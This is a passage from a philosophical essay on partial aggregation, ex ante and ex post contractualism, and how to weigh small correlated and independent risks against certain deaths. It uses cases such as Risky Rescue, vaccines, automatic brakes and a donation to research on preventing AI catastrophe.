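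There may also be no single treatment of risk that suits every case. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that ex ante reasoning suits choices in which everyone's claims support the same option when the agent must act, because anyone whose claim might later conflict has a duty to waive it. Funding a vaccine could be such a choice if there is no rival use for the money. A ministry could then approve the vaccine based on each child's prospects without having to agree with Daniels about Alice, who wants the same tablets as the other five.

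### What a person could be asked to give up

Kelleher drops pairwise comparison when deaths compete with risks of death but keeps it when deaths compete with headaches. Partial aggregation seems a natural way to explain the difference, and Mann, starting from Voorhoeve's version, defends it against prominent objections. But relevance is harder to judge when a death competes with a small risk of death than when it competes with a headache.

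Voorhoeve bases a claim's relevance on how much a person may favour herself. Most people think that a woman may keep her own legs even if sacrificing them would save a stranger's life, but that she may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Now suppose that a third party can either treat her headache or save the stranger. If she would have had to accept the headache to save the stranger herself, she can't justify insisting on treatment at the stranger's expense, so her claim doesn't count. The same is true of anyone else with a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh the death. Claims to keep one's legs do count, and enough of them might outweigh the death.

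Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, applies a similar idea to public spending on health. Voorhoeve argues that an official should count a person's claim if and only if the official could sympathise with that person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. He bases this rule partly on sympathy with each person taken separately and partly on respect for the person who has most at stake.

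Curran turns the account into what she calls the sacrifice test. A claim against harm A is relevant to a competing claim against harm B only if a person may let a stranger suffer B rather than suffer A herself. She applies the test to risk with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. No one else is near, and the child will probably suffocate without help. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so although Harry can see no traffic, there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him as he crosses.

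Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If so, a claim against a tiny risk of death fails the test when it competes with a claim against near-certain death. The claims of the 100 million citizens whom Arthur could protect by funding AI research then cannot be added together to outweigh those of his ten patients, just as many people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death. She reaches the same result from the reasons for limiting aggregation. Ex ante, each citizen loses only a slight improvement in her prospects, and nobody will experience the sum of those losses. Weighing those losses against a patient's life seems as disrespectful as weighing up the passengers' delays in Late Train.

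The test concerns what a person must give up, which need not involve taking on a new danger. Lazar stresses this point about duties of rescue generally in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. Harry would be closer to one of Arthur's citizens if he already had a small risk of dying and owned a pill that would remove it, but the child needed the pill to survive. Giving up the pill seems at least as clearly required as stepping into the road, so Kelleher's distinction between imposing risks and failing to reduce them doesn't help the citizens.

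### How far Risky Rescue reaches

The Risky Rescue case depends only on how much a person stands to lose, not on AI, the distant future or whether risks are correlated. Its lesson should therefore apply to any policy that gives each person a similarly small benefit.

Curran does not say how large Harry's risk is, but other judgements suggest a rough range. Lazar thinks a person would plausibly have to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million headaches. It would be odd if she could refuse the same risk to save a child's life. The American rule on automatic braking lowers an average person's lifetime risk by slightly less, about one in 12,000. By the sacrifice test, that person's claim to the brakes is therefore irrelevant to a dying patient's claim. The rule would save about 28,800 people over 80 years. If the same money could save one known patient, a partial aggregationist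 who follows Curran would have to choose the patient.

The rotavirus vaccine does no better, since it removes a one-in-175,000 risk of death and a one-in-86 chance of a hospital stay. Harry could hardly refuse to save the child because crossing the road gave him a one-in-86 chance of a few days in hospital. The asteroid telescope and small improvements at nuclear plants offer each person even less.

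The diphtheria vaccine probably passes. Few people would blame Harry for staying on the pavement if crossing carried a one-in-150 risk of death. People might also excuse him for refusing a 0.3 per cent risk, which is the chance of dying from malaria that one critic of Fischer's argument for bednets assigned to an unprotected child. The sacrifice test therefore gives Fischer a reason he lacked for placing the threshold of relevance above the risk from an AI catastrophe and below the risk from malaria. But that threshold separates large benefits from small ones, so while it keeps bednets and diphtheria vaccination, it excludes several accepted policies, namely the brakes, the rotavirus vaccine and the telescope, along with the AI research.

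For someone who reasons ex ante, Curran's concession about natural disasters must extend to road safety, because the brakes fail the test even though road deaths happen one at a time. A partial aggregationist could treat independent risks more favourably only by reasoning ex post.

To show how extreme the ex ante result can be, Francis imagines a lottery that will select a trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy to die unless we intervene. We can save either them or the left hand of a Californian named Ted. Each Andromedan faces only a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it seems plausible that a person would have to accept that risk to save a stranger's hand. If so, no Andromedan has a relevant claim, and the ex ante view implies that we should save Ted's hand.

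### One rescuer or a hundred thousand

A defender of prevention could question the verdict on Harry. Curran reports an objection that people may react differently to an abstract case, in which someone can save the choking child only by entering a lottery with a very small chance of death. Entering a death lottery sounds more sinister than crossing a road. Curran isn't sure she shares the intuition, and she gives more weight anyway to how people handle everyday risks, especially if a theory is supposed to guide practice.

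Some features of the everyday case might distort our judgement, but the objection still seems weak. The child is in front of Harry, he can look both ways, and he has crossed many roads for much worse reasons. An official dividing a budget sees only numbers, as the lottery entrant does. But someone who would refuse a one-in-a-million lottery to save a child would have to explain why she runs comparable risks to buy popcorn, and if the numbers are the same, the unfamiliar wording is a poor reason for letting the child die.

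It is more promising to accept that Harry must cross but deny that this settles what a whole population may be asked to give up. When Harry crosses alone, the expected loss is a tiny fraction of one life. Suppose instead that the child would survive only if 100,000 people crossed, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed. About ten of them would probably die. Each might be obliged to take that risk as a lone rescuer, but it is very hard to believe that all 100,000 are obliged to take it together. Hope's miner case has the same figures for its largest rescue party, so it includes the combined risk to many rescuers that Risky Rescue leaves out.

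If saving the child required 100,000 people to have a headache each, it would still seem that they all had a duty to put up with it. Multiplying the risks of death, by contrast, seems to remove that duty. This difference is a reason to doubt Curran's comparison between the claims of people facing tiny risks and those of people with headaches.

A strict defender of individual claims can answer that each person must give way because of how her stake compares with the child's, and that she isn't entitled to complain about what the other 99,999 stand to lose. This answer is consistent, but it makes the expected deaths of ten rescuers irrelevant to whether the rescue should go ahead. Anyone who thinks those deaths matter must let the decision-maker consider what is likely to happen to the group as well as what each member risks.

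### Adding up risks of death but not headaches

Lazar keeps Voorhoeve's link between relevance and duties of rescue, but thinks that these duties can depend on how many people need help. A woman might have to give up the chance to save both her own legs if that would spare enough other people the loss of one leg each. On his version of partial aggregation, we should therefore decide whether a patient's claim prevails by comparing it with all the relevant claims on the other side taken together.

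He sets four conditions that a theory of partial aggregation must meet under risk:

- Risks of similar harms add up, however small each one is. If more than five million people each face a one-in-ten-million risk of death, we should protect them rather than one person whose risk is one in two.
- No number of risks of a headache can outweigh one person's high risk of death.
- Enough headaches can outweigh a very low risk of death. People may take painkillers before driving, although in rare cases the side effects could make them lose control of the car.
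- Such risks can remain permissible when people take them so often that someone will almost certainly die. Governments plant trees beside highways for their beauty, and sooner or later a driver will be killed by hitting one.

Lazar shows that the obvious approach, multiplying the moral value of each outcome by its probability, breaks the rule about headaches. Suppose that Xavier has a 99 per cent risk of death and there is a 10 per cent chance that a billion other people will all get a headache. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000 units. Curing a headache is worth 1 unit if Xavier turns out not to need help, and nothing if he does. The expected value of treating Xavier is 990,000. The expected value of treating the others is 1,000,000, because there is a one-in-1,000 chance that he is well and they are ill, and curing a billion headaches would then be worth a billion units. The approach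 therefore favours treating the others because of an outcome that will almost certainly not happen.

The ex ante version of partial aggregation fails the condition about similar harms. Lazar agrees with Curran that one person could have to accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death to spare someone else a one-in-two risk. But he thinks it is obviously wrong to conclude that we should help the person at greater risk no matter how many others need protection. He also rejects treating the anti-aggregative view as one consideration that total well-being can outweigh, because preventing enough headaches would then outweigh saving a life.

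He proposes a hybrid of ex ante and ex post reasoning, which he motivates with two planned terrorist attacks, one on a subway station and the other on an airport lounge. Each would kill 100 people on average, but more people pass through the subway, so each person there faces a lower risk. The amount of danger someone would have to accept to prevent either attack seems to depend on the 100 expected deaths and hardly at all on how widely the risk is spread.

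In an early version of Lazar's theory, a person's claim prevails unless the expected harm to others is so great that she would be required to give up her own rescue to prevent it. Lazar finds this too wasteful. If she were required to accept a one-in-two risk of death only if doing so prevented at least 100 expected deaths, we would have to remove her risk, which amounts to half an expected death, rather than prevent 99. In his final version, her claim gives way as soon as the relevant expected harms to others outweigh it. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, their ten expected deaths outweigh her half of one. When similar harms are at stake on both sides, the theory favours preventing more of them. It protects a person absolutely only when the competing harms are too slight to be relevant, as headaches are when she faces a high risk of death.

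In Alice's case, this would give the medicine to the million people at risk, as Daniels wants, because five expected deaths outweigh one. It would also fund the volcano project, the brakes and the rotavirus vaccine ahead of treating a single dying patient. But it has no special rule for risks that strike everyone together, so it also favours Arthur's AI research, by 50 expected deaths to ten.

Francis reaches a similar verdict in a case much like Arthur's. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans will certainly die. We can either remove the danger to the New Yorkers or rescue the Texans. Protecting New York would save 800 lives in expectation but would very probably save nobody. Francis accepts partial aggregation but still thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, on the ground that a small risk of death is relevant to certain death.

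Lazar's theory has an implication that some opponents of aggregation will not accept. Suppose that if we cure a great many people's headaches, one person out of a billion will die, and nobody knows who. Each person faces only a tiny risk, so nobody has a protected claim to life, and curing enough headaches can outweigh the death. Lazar defends this by arguing that respect for other people depends partly on what the agent knows. He could probably prevent a murder today by calling the right person in Brazil, but he breaches no duty of rescue because he doesn't know whom to call. The analogy is imperfect, because an official who cures the headaches does know how to prevent the death, which is to leave the headaches uncured.

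### Many choices in a row

Lazar's condition about repeated risks is a response to an argument in Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013). It is plausible both that we should save one life rather than cure any number of headaches and that we may give a person a headache cure that carries a tiny risk of killing her. Dougherty argues that these judgements are inconsistent. If a cure kills one recipient in a million and we give it to many millions of people, each dose seems permissible, but together the doses sacrifice lives to cure headaches.

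Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases involving risk to argue for the stronger conclusion that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. If he is right, an opponent of aggregation has to fall back on strict pairwise comparison. That view requires giving Alice the medicine however many people are at risk, and it rules out funding the brakes as well as the AI research whenever a dying patient needs the money.

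Safety budgets show why repeated choices are a problem for views that ignore relatively weak claims. Suppose that a claim counts only if it is at least 1/100,000 as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that each year a treasury can either pay for automatic brakes or save one dying patient. In any single year the brakes would lower each person's risk of death by about one in a million, so each person's claim to them is too weak to count and the treasury saves the patient. After 80 years it has saved 80 patients, and about 28,800 people whom the brakes would have saved have died on the roads. If the treasury had made one decision for the whole period, each person's claim to the brakes would have been about 1/12,000 as strong as a patient's. Those claims would have counted, and together they would have far outweighed the patients' claims.

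Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies to Horton that risk isn't the source of the problem, because the same arguments work when every outcome is certain. Wu finds that partial aggregation conflicts with certain principles about how choices made over time should fit together. He argues against those principles, partly because they clash with common intuitions about circular preferences and about what people may do for their own sake. A partial aggregationist could therefore accept that 80 yearly decisions and a single decision covering the same 80 years call for different answers. This may be tolerable for an individual donor, but a government would still have to decide whether to judge road safety by the year or by the lifetime, and the sacrifice test does not determine which to use.

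How officials group people can matter as much as the period they consider. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart responds to another of Horton's arguments, that partial aggregationists must accept one of two awkward results. On some versions of their view, a losing group can become the winner by gaining a few weak claims, even though its rival gains more and stronger ones. On other versions, two groups that each win separately can lose when they are merged and the groups they beat are merged too. Hart denies that this dilemma is fatal. But health ministries often merge and divide programmes, so a patient who had a better claim to the money than either of two vaccination programmes might, when grouped with another successful patient, lose to the two programmes combined.

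## Justifying policies by the lives they can be expected to save

An official who reasons ex post can defend automatic braking by appealing to the people it will almost certainly save. If the government treats a dying patient instead, someone whom the brakes would have saved will die on the road. That person loses as much as the patient would have lost, so her claim is as strong as his, even if the brakes lower each road user's risk only slightly. The same argument supports a vaccine that reaches millions of people.

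A case from Sophia Reibetanz shows why this reasoning is attractive. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. One of them is certain to set it off unless you go out in bad weather and clear it, which will give you pneumonia. The explosion would harm its victim ten times as much as pneumonia would harm you. Ex ante, each labourer has a one per cent chance of being the victim, so his claim is only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thinks this is the wrong answer because, as Suikkanen explains, we already know somebody will be injured, and not knowing who is no reason to discount his claim.

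In Reibetanz's field example, there will be exactly one victim. But an official must estimate how likely a policy is to save anyone, which depends on whether the risks to different people are independent or correlated.

### The chance of saving anyone

Suppose a policy lowers the risk of death by r for each of n people, and the risks are independent. The chance that the policy does not save a given person is 1 − r, so the chance that it saves nobody is (1 − r)^n. When r is small, this is very close to e^(−nr), where e is about 2.718. The chance of saving at least one person is therefore about 1 − e^(−nr).

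If a policy lowers the risk of death by r for each of n people, and their risks are fully correlated, the chance that the policy saves anyone is only r, however large n is. The expected number of lives saved is nr whether the risks are correlated or independent.

In Catastrophic Risk, n is 100 million and r is five in ten million, so Arthur's donation to AI research saves 50 lives in expectation. If the citizens' risks were independent, the donation's chance of saving nobody would be e^(−50), or about one in five thousand billion billion, and it would probably save between 36 and 64 people. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one, so the donation has only one chance in two million of saving anybody.

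When risks are independent, a policy expected to save even a few lives is nearly certain to save someone. The chance of saving at least one person is 63 per cent if the policy is expected to save one life, 95 per cent if it is expected to save three, and more than 99 per cent if it is expected to save five. The American braking rule, at 360 lives a year, is far above this level, as is the rotavirus vaccine, which has prevented roughly 20 deaths a year in the United States.

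Many real risks lie between the two extremes. Suppose people are in groups of k, and the hazard kills either everyone in a group or no one in it. The chance of saving anyone is then about 1 − e^(−nr/k). With Arthur's figures, that chance would be 63 per cent for groups of 50 and one per cent for groups of 5,000. The expected number of lives saved would still be 50 in both cases.

### Where the defence stops

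Curran agrees that ex post reasoning would favour the research if the risks were independent. About 100 citizens would die if the ten patients were treated, whereas about 60 people would die if the research were funded (50 citizens and the ten patients). Everyone saved by either option has a claim against almost certain death. Someone who lets numbers break ties between equal claims should therefore fund the research, and so should a partial aggregationist.

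She denies that this calculation applies to the actual case, because either nobody dies or 100 million people do, and there is no possible outcome in which 50 or 100 citizens die. Each citizen's discounted claim is worth 0.5 units, the same as it is ex ante, and the patients win every comparison. Steuwer points out that the two methods always agree when a risk is fully correlated, since how we describe the claimants makes no difference if they all have the same outcome.

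We can imagine ranking the people whom a policy might save. The first person's claim against death is discounted by the chance that the policy saves nobody, and the fiftieth person's by the chance that it saves fewer than 50 people. The strengths of these claims add up to the expected number of lives saved, however the risk is spread. If Arthur's donation reduced independent risks, the first 30 claims would be almost undiscounted and the fiftieth would have about half its full strength. If the risks were correlated, the same total would be divided equally among 100 million people. The correlation doesn't matter to a utilitarian, who looks only at the total, but it matters a great deal to anyone who compares individual claims.

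Partial aggregationists could still try to add the citizens' small claims together. Curran replies that Arthur could not justify this to the patients, because he doesn't expect anyone else to die, or to suffer the harm that the combined claim represents, if he saves them. She also says that the citizens' claims fail the sacrifice test, as they did ex ante.

Curran concludes that ex post reasoning supports a project only if we can reasonably expect it to prevent a harm comparable to the one we leave untreated. Safety measures against independent risks meet this condition, but most work on catastrophes does not. She regards it as an open empirical question whether any project aimed at the very far future meets it.

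### Is the difference counterintuitive?

Curran thinks the large difference between two donations with the same expected benefit is less counterintuitive than it first appears. In her view, expected totals have no moral importance of their own, but they are useful when they show what will probably happen, because that determines what we can say to the people we don't help. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would otherwise have died. In the actual case, he would have to admit that he was letting them die to prevent something that would almost certainly never have happened.

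This answer is persuasive at odds of one in two million. We can test whether correlation makes it persuasive by keeping the expected benefit at 50 lives and changing the odds, supposing each time that the donation saves either a whole group or nobody.

| Chance that the donation saves anyone | People saved if it does | Strength of each person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 500,000 |
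| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | 100 million | 0.5 |

Pairwise comparison favours the ten patients over every version except the certain one. It would favour them even over a 90 per cent chance of saving a million people, since each of the million would have a claim of 900,000 units against a patient's almost 1,000,000. Hardly anyone would accept that. A partial aggregationist can avoid this result by adding the stronger claims together. If she counts a claim as relevant when it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, she will take the even chance of saving 100 people and reject the one-in-100 chance of saving 5,000.

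In every version, the people in each group share a single fate, yet the case for the patients seems weak near the top of the table and strong at the bottom. Our reaction to Catastrophic Risk therefore seems to depend mainly on how improbable the benefit is. People who accept adding claims together may share that reaction. Curran notes that philosophers who discuss longtermism also disagree about whether very small chances of enormous benefits should dominate our decisions.

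In the three Californian cases described earlier, a roulette wheel kills exactly one person, separate guns may kill any number, and a gas kills everyone or no one. Each causes one death in expectation. The guns have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person, a 26 per cent chance of killing at least two and an 8 per cent chance of killing at least three. Steuwer argues that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too, so an ex post reasoner should want to treat all three cases alike, whether the risks are independent or correlated. But if she discounts claims by their improbability, she must treat the gas as far easier to justify than the wheel.

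Curran could answer that preventing a definite harm has special importance. Steuwer discusses such an argument from Victor Tadros, who compares an option that will kill exactly one person with an option that has a 75 per cent chance of killing somebody, including a 25 per cent chance of killing two. Both cause one death in expectation, but Tadros prefers the second because it might kill nobody. Steuwer objects that this preference gives less weight to the second person's death than to the first's. A citizen threatened by an AI catastrophe could make the same complaint to Curran. Her risk of dying is no smaller than it would be if the risks were independent, and it is hard to justify giving her less weight because everyone else in the country would die too.

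### The people a policy will kill

The same arithmetic applies to the deaths that a policy causes. Elizabeth Ashford objected in 2003 that Scanlon's theory would prohibit socially useful activities such as aviation. If enough planes fly for long enough, one will almost certainly fall on somebody. That person has a claim to be spared death, while most passengers would lose only time or money if flights stopped.

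Fried extends the objection to driving and to building skyscrapers. She calls the result "moral gridlock", a phrase she borrows from John Broome. James hoped to avoid this gridlock by reading contractualism ex ante.

Scanlon answered that a general ban on risky conduct would be "too confining", and that people may act if they take reasonable precautions. Fried thinks this abandons his method of comparing burdens. Such a ban would burden each person much less than death burdens its victim, so it can seem too confining only if we add up the burdens on everyone. She also denies that contractualists can avoid this problem by saying that useful activities merely impose risks. If a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million, ten million injections will kill about ten people. We can describe this programme as imposing a tiny risk on each recipient or as practically certain to kill several people,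 and Fried sees no moral difference between the descriptions.

This makes it hard to use ex post reasoning selectively. An official who relies on statistical certainty to defend road safety also has to accept it as an objection to air travel.

Vaccination can face the objection too. Steuwer imagines a disease that would leave all 40 million Californians limping for two months, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills one recipient in four million. Each person would be wise to accept the vaccine, since an American's lifetime risk of being struck by lightning is more than 22 times as high. But vaccinating everyone would kill about ten people, and almost certainly at least one, whose claim to stay alive would defeat anyone's claim to avoid a limp. The diphtheria vaccine doesn't have this problem because, even if it killed a few recipients, people on both sides would have claims against death,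 and far more of those claims would favour vaccination.

### Discounting by improbability

One reply is to count a person's death in full only when we know that someone will die. Steuwer thinks this distinction is too sensitive to remote possibilities. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people is harmed and which benefits. Somebody seems certain to be harmed, but the coin could land on its edge and harm nobody. That slight chance shouldn't change how we judge the toss morally.

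Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, proposed discounting claims by their improbability instead, so that a small change in the chance of harm makes only a small change in the strength of a claim. Curran illustrates the need for this with a new flight path over a remote island. The path would shorten many people's journeys but expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Suppose the risk is one in ten million, the shorter journey is worth 1 unit to each passenger, and the islander's undiscounted claim is worth 1,000,000 units. Without discounting, we would have to forbid the path. If we discount the islander's claim by its improbability, it is worth only 0.1 units, less than a single passenger's claim.

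Discounting solves the problem for the island but not for aviation as a whole. An ex post reasoner discounts by the chance that nobody will be killed, and that chance is close to zero across the world's air traffic. Whether an activity is permissible may then depend on how much of it we consider at once.

Steuwer makes this point with a case about polluted water. Every Californian will lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical to the water, and the chemical gives each person an independent one-in-40-million chance of dying. Suppose losing a finger is a harm of 20,000 units and dying is a harm of 1 million. If the state government decides for everyone, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will die, so the strongest claim against the chemical is worth about 630,000 units and the state must not use it. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance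 of a death is only about 1.1 per cent, so the strongest claim is worth about 11,000 units and the county may use the chemical. Steuwer finds it absurd that, if California consisted of equally small counties, each of them could permissibly do what the state could not, although every resident would face the same risk either way.

The ex post defence of safety policy has the same weakness. The United States can be certain of saving lives by requiring automatic brakes, but a town of 10,000 people that paid for the same brakes would have only about a one per cent chance of saving anyone in a given year. A dying patient's claim would be about 100 times as strong as any claim to the town's brakes, even though each resident would gain as much safety as under the national rule.

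According to Suikkanen, Sune Holm, who also defends the ex post view, tries to answer the objection about aviation partly by arguing that such activities also save lives and prevent other serious burdens. If grounding all aircraft would lead to deaths, people on both sides have claims against death. This is a good defence of air ambulances and much freight, but a poor one of holiday flights or sports stadiums. The reply also requires some way of choosing between equally strong claims. Fried objected that nearly every activity carries some remote chance of death, so contractualists who let numbers break ties between deaths may end up aggregating in almost every case.

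### Objecting to risk as well as harm

Suikkanen proposes a larger change, which is to let people object both to the harms they have suffered under a principle and to the risks they have had to live with under it. In an example he takes from James Lenman, Jones puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber, points it at Smith and pulls the trigger. Smith can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also object to being shot. Suikkanen adds these two objections together because they belong to the same person, but he doesn't add one person's objections to another's.

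He uses this idea to defend choosing Frick's Vaccine 2, which fails one child in 1,000, over Vaccine 1, which saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can object to her paralysis and to having lived under a policy that was certain to paralyse her. A child whom Vaccine 2 fails can object to her death and to the small risk of death she lived with. If objections to risk are weighty enough, the paralysed child has the stronger combined objection, and the government may choose Vaccine 2.

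On the scale Rüger suggests for this case, death is a loss of 10 units and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2. If the strength of an objection to a risk is proportional to the expected loss, then an expected loss must have a surprisingly large weight, more than four times that of an equal loss that someone actually suffers. A child who was certain to be paralysed would then have a much stronger objection to the prospect than to the paralysis itself.

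Suikkanen doesn't specify how much weight risks should have. He regards it as an advantage that some version of his theory will match the right verdicts in cases of this kind, whatever they are. But this flexibility weakens the theory as a defence of vaccination, because we would already need to know that the vaccine was permissible to choose the weight.

He also applies the theory to Frick's case of a choice between rescue and prevention. A miner named Gareth is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, saving two lives in expectation. Suikkanen wants to explain why we should rescue Gareth here but should choose prevention if there are a million other miners and it would save 20,000. In the small mine, he says, Gareth can object both to dying and to being abandoned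 by people who had assured him of their help, while the miners who die in later accidents can object only to their deaths. In the large mine, those who die can also object to having lived under a dangerous rule, because a society that always put rescue first, even when prevention would save so many more lives, would expose everyone to serious risks throughout their lives.

However, prevention reduces each miner's risk by the same two percentage points in both mines. The rule seems more dangerous in the large mine only to someone who doesn't yet know whether she will work there. Suikkanen therefore needs something like the argument from standing rules, which has difficulty with people who already know their own position.

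His proposal does little to justify catastrophe prevention. If Arthur funds the patients, there will almost certainly be no AI catastrophe, and each citizen can then object only to having lived with a slightly higher risk. That objection is extremely weak compared with a patient's objection to dying.

### Relevance before discounting

Partial aggregationists who reason ex post have to discount claims and decide which ones are relevant. Curran discounts first. This shrinks the citizens' claims to 0.5 units each, which makes them irrelevant to the patients' claims, so Arthur never adds them up. Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to her that Arthur could judge relevance first. Arthur would then compare death with death, find the citizens' claims relevant, and discount them afterwards. Together they would be worth 50 million units against the patients' 10 million, so he would have to fund the research.

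Curran rejects this order because of what it implies for the flight path. Before any discounting, the islander has a claim against death and each passenger has a claim to a slightly shorter journey. The passengers' claims are therefore irrelevant, nobody weighs them against the islander's small risk, and the authorities must forbid the path, even if the risk is one in a trillion. An ex post view that worked this way would prohibit almost any convenience that might conceivably kill someone.

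This is a strong objection to judging relevance before discounting, but a partial aggregationist could combine the two methods by comparing the full harm each claimant might suffer with the strongest competing claim after discounting. A citizen's possible death is as serious as a patient's, so the citizens' claims would be relevant and she would favour the research. A passenger's lost time is worth more than the islander's discounted claim of 0.1, so the passengers' claims would be relevant too, and the authorities could open the flight path. The island case therefore doesn't establish that Arthur must treat the patients.

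The combined rule makes even the smallest risk of death relevant to any other claim, and Steuwer raises a difficulty for views of this kind. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If that risk is relevant, it breaks the tie, and we must save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Many opponents of aggregation think such a trivial consideration shouldn't decide who lives. They may therefore prefer Curran's order, but anyone who accepts Lazar's principle that small risks of similar harms add up has already rejected that order.

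### Unlucky and doomed victims

Steuwer's own view, objective ex ante contractualism, depends on the difference between chance and ignorance. In his case Dust, the government must choose between Bob Johnson's leg and the life of one Californian with a hidden genetic predisposition. The figure of one in 40 million reflects only our ignorance of who she is. The same person fits that description whatever the government does, so her claim against death keeps its full strength.

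To show why this matters, Steuwer imagines a president trying to justify the decision to whoever will be killed. In Dust, the president can address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", who is one particular person. If the victim will be selected by a roulette wheel, the president can only address whoever turns out to die, which could be any of 40 million people. Bob Johnson could reasonably ask for whose sake he is losing his leg. If the government spares California, the wheel never spins, so there will never be a particular person for whose sake he lost it.

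A patient could ask the same question of an official who funds automatic brakes instead of his treatment. The official can say that the brakes will save hundreds of people, but she cannot point to anyone who is already bound to die without them, because road deaths depend on countless events that haven't happened yet. Someone who reasons ex post would answer that hundreds of real people will die without the brakes, whoever they turn out to be.

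Steuwer also supports the distinction by comparing lotteries. Someone who loses a fair lottery could have won, whereas someone the organisers excluded in advance never had a chance. A critic might reply that if the laws of physics determine everything, no loser could have won. Steuwer answers that chance can be real at the level at which people make decisions. Tiny differences in force may determine how a coin lands, but nobody can choose to toss it with exactly the force that produces heads. People can only choose to toss the coin, and that choice leaves the result open.

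This gives Steuwer an answer to the objection about aviation. Air crashes, road accidents and injuries on building sites are matters of chance in his sense, so their future victims have only small claims against these activities. But then, when a patient needs the money, only the small claims of future road victims support the braking rule. The certainty that the rule will save hundreds of people doesn't strengthen the case for it.

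The strength of a child's claim to a vaccine depends on what determines which children the disease kills. If everyone catches it and it kills only children with a hidden immune defect, those children will die without the vaccine, and their claims to it are as strong as a dying patient's. If it kills at random, each child has a claim only in proportion to her risk. A vaccine that prevents 20 deaths could therefore have priority over treating a patient in the first case but not in the second, although the ministry could expect the same number of deaths in both.

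Like other ex ante views, Steuwer's treats independent and correlated risks the same way. Curran's reason for putting brakes ahead of AI research depends on distinguishing them, so it does not apply on Steuwer's view.

Asteroids are harder to classify. An asteroid's path is largely settled long before it arrives, so if one is going to hit a city that nobody evacuates, the inhabitants are doomed rather than unlucky. But whereas the government in Dust knows that one Californian is doomed, astronomers don't know that anyone is. They would presumably have to discount the claims of people who may not be in danger, which would leave the case for detection as weak as before.

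Steuwer accepts that his view favours people who are already fated to die over larger numbers who only face a risk. But he limits this by comparing claims to rights, which many philosophers think we may override to avert a great enough disaster. He says a large enough number of statistical victims could likewise justify setting contractualism aside. How we count those victims matters a great deal, because Arthur's donation would prevent 50 deaths in expectation, which may be too few to justify an exception, while the catastrophe it guards against would kill 100 million people.

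## Two defences of disaster prevention that leave out AI catastrophe

Ex post reasoning supports automatic brakes, but it doesn't obviously support the engineering project in Natural Disaster, which would leave Donald to die for a 0.05 per cent chance of saving a city from a volcano.

Curran offers two ways to justify such projects. The programme defence is that a government protects many places from many hazards, and can expect the whole programme to save lives even if each project probably won't. The reliability defence is that some measures are sure to work if the disaster comes, so they become more likely to save somebody as time passes. She argues that neither defence covers typical work on far-future catastrophes, such as those that AI might cause.

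Both defences require ex post reasoning. Someone who judges only by individual prospects will see no difference between protecting one city and protecting thousands, since each resident's risk falls by one in 2,000 either way.

### From one lottery to thousands

Curran explains the programme defence with a pair of cases. In Lottery, you can either save one life or receive one of the N tickets in a lottery. If your ticket wins, 100,000 people who would otherwise die are saved. N is between about 3 and 100,000, so the ticket saves more than one life in expectation but probably saves nobody. If N is 2,000, which gives the same odds as the volcano, each of the 100,000 people has a claim worth 500 units, on the scale where a certain death counts as 1,000,000. Pairwise comparison therefore favours saving the one person.

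In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or receive one ticket in each of X separate lotteries. Each ticket has a 1/N chance of winning, and a win saves 100,000 people. The chance of losing every lottery is (1 − 1/N)^X, which is close to e^(−X/N) when N is large. Curran says that the chance of a win rises as X approaches N, but X must be well above N before a win is nearly certain.

| Number of separate lotteries | Chance of at least one win | Number of cities, if each faces a 0.05 per cent risk |
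|---|---|---|
| 0.69 × N | 50 per cent | 1,390 |
| N | 63 per cent | 2,000 |
| 1.2 × N | 70 per cent | 2,410 |
| 3 × N | 95 per cent | 5,990 |
| 4.6 × N | 99 per cent | 9,210 |

No government could repeat Natural Disaster this many times. Even 1,390 cities of ten million would contain nearly 14 billion people, more than the world's population. A real programme would have to include smaller places and more frequent hazards. Curran's own example is protection against flooding in several parts of a country, and the defence works well there. Suppose a flood wall has a 2 per cent chance each year of averting a fatal flood. Thirty such walls on different rivers would have a 95 per cent chance of averting at least one such flood within five years.

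Each project leaves one more patient untreated, so a government that protects 5,990 cities leaves 5,990 people like Donald untreated. Curran treats a very slightly discounted claim against death as equal to an undiscounted one, so the larger group can take priority, and ten million residents easily outnumber the patients. They might not if each disaster would kill only 4,000 people. Each project would then save two lives in expectation for each patient left untreated, but if the programme covered 5,990 cities, only the first 4,000 people would be nearly certain to be saved. It would have to cover more than 15,000 cities before the nearly certain claims outnumbered the patients.

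### A 70 per cent chance of saving lives

Curran admits that the programme defence applies only when success is almost certain. If a programme has a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, each person it might save has a claim worth 700,000 units, which is outweighed by a single patient's claim of 1,000,000. She thinks we shouldn't dismiss such a programme out of hand. On a strict comparison even a 99 per cent chance is not enough, so the defence depends on rounding up the strongest claims, and contractualism doesn't specify where the rounding should stop.

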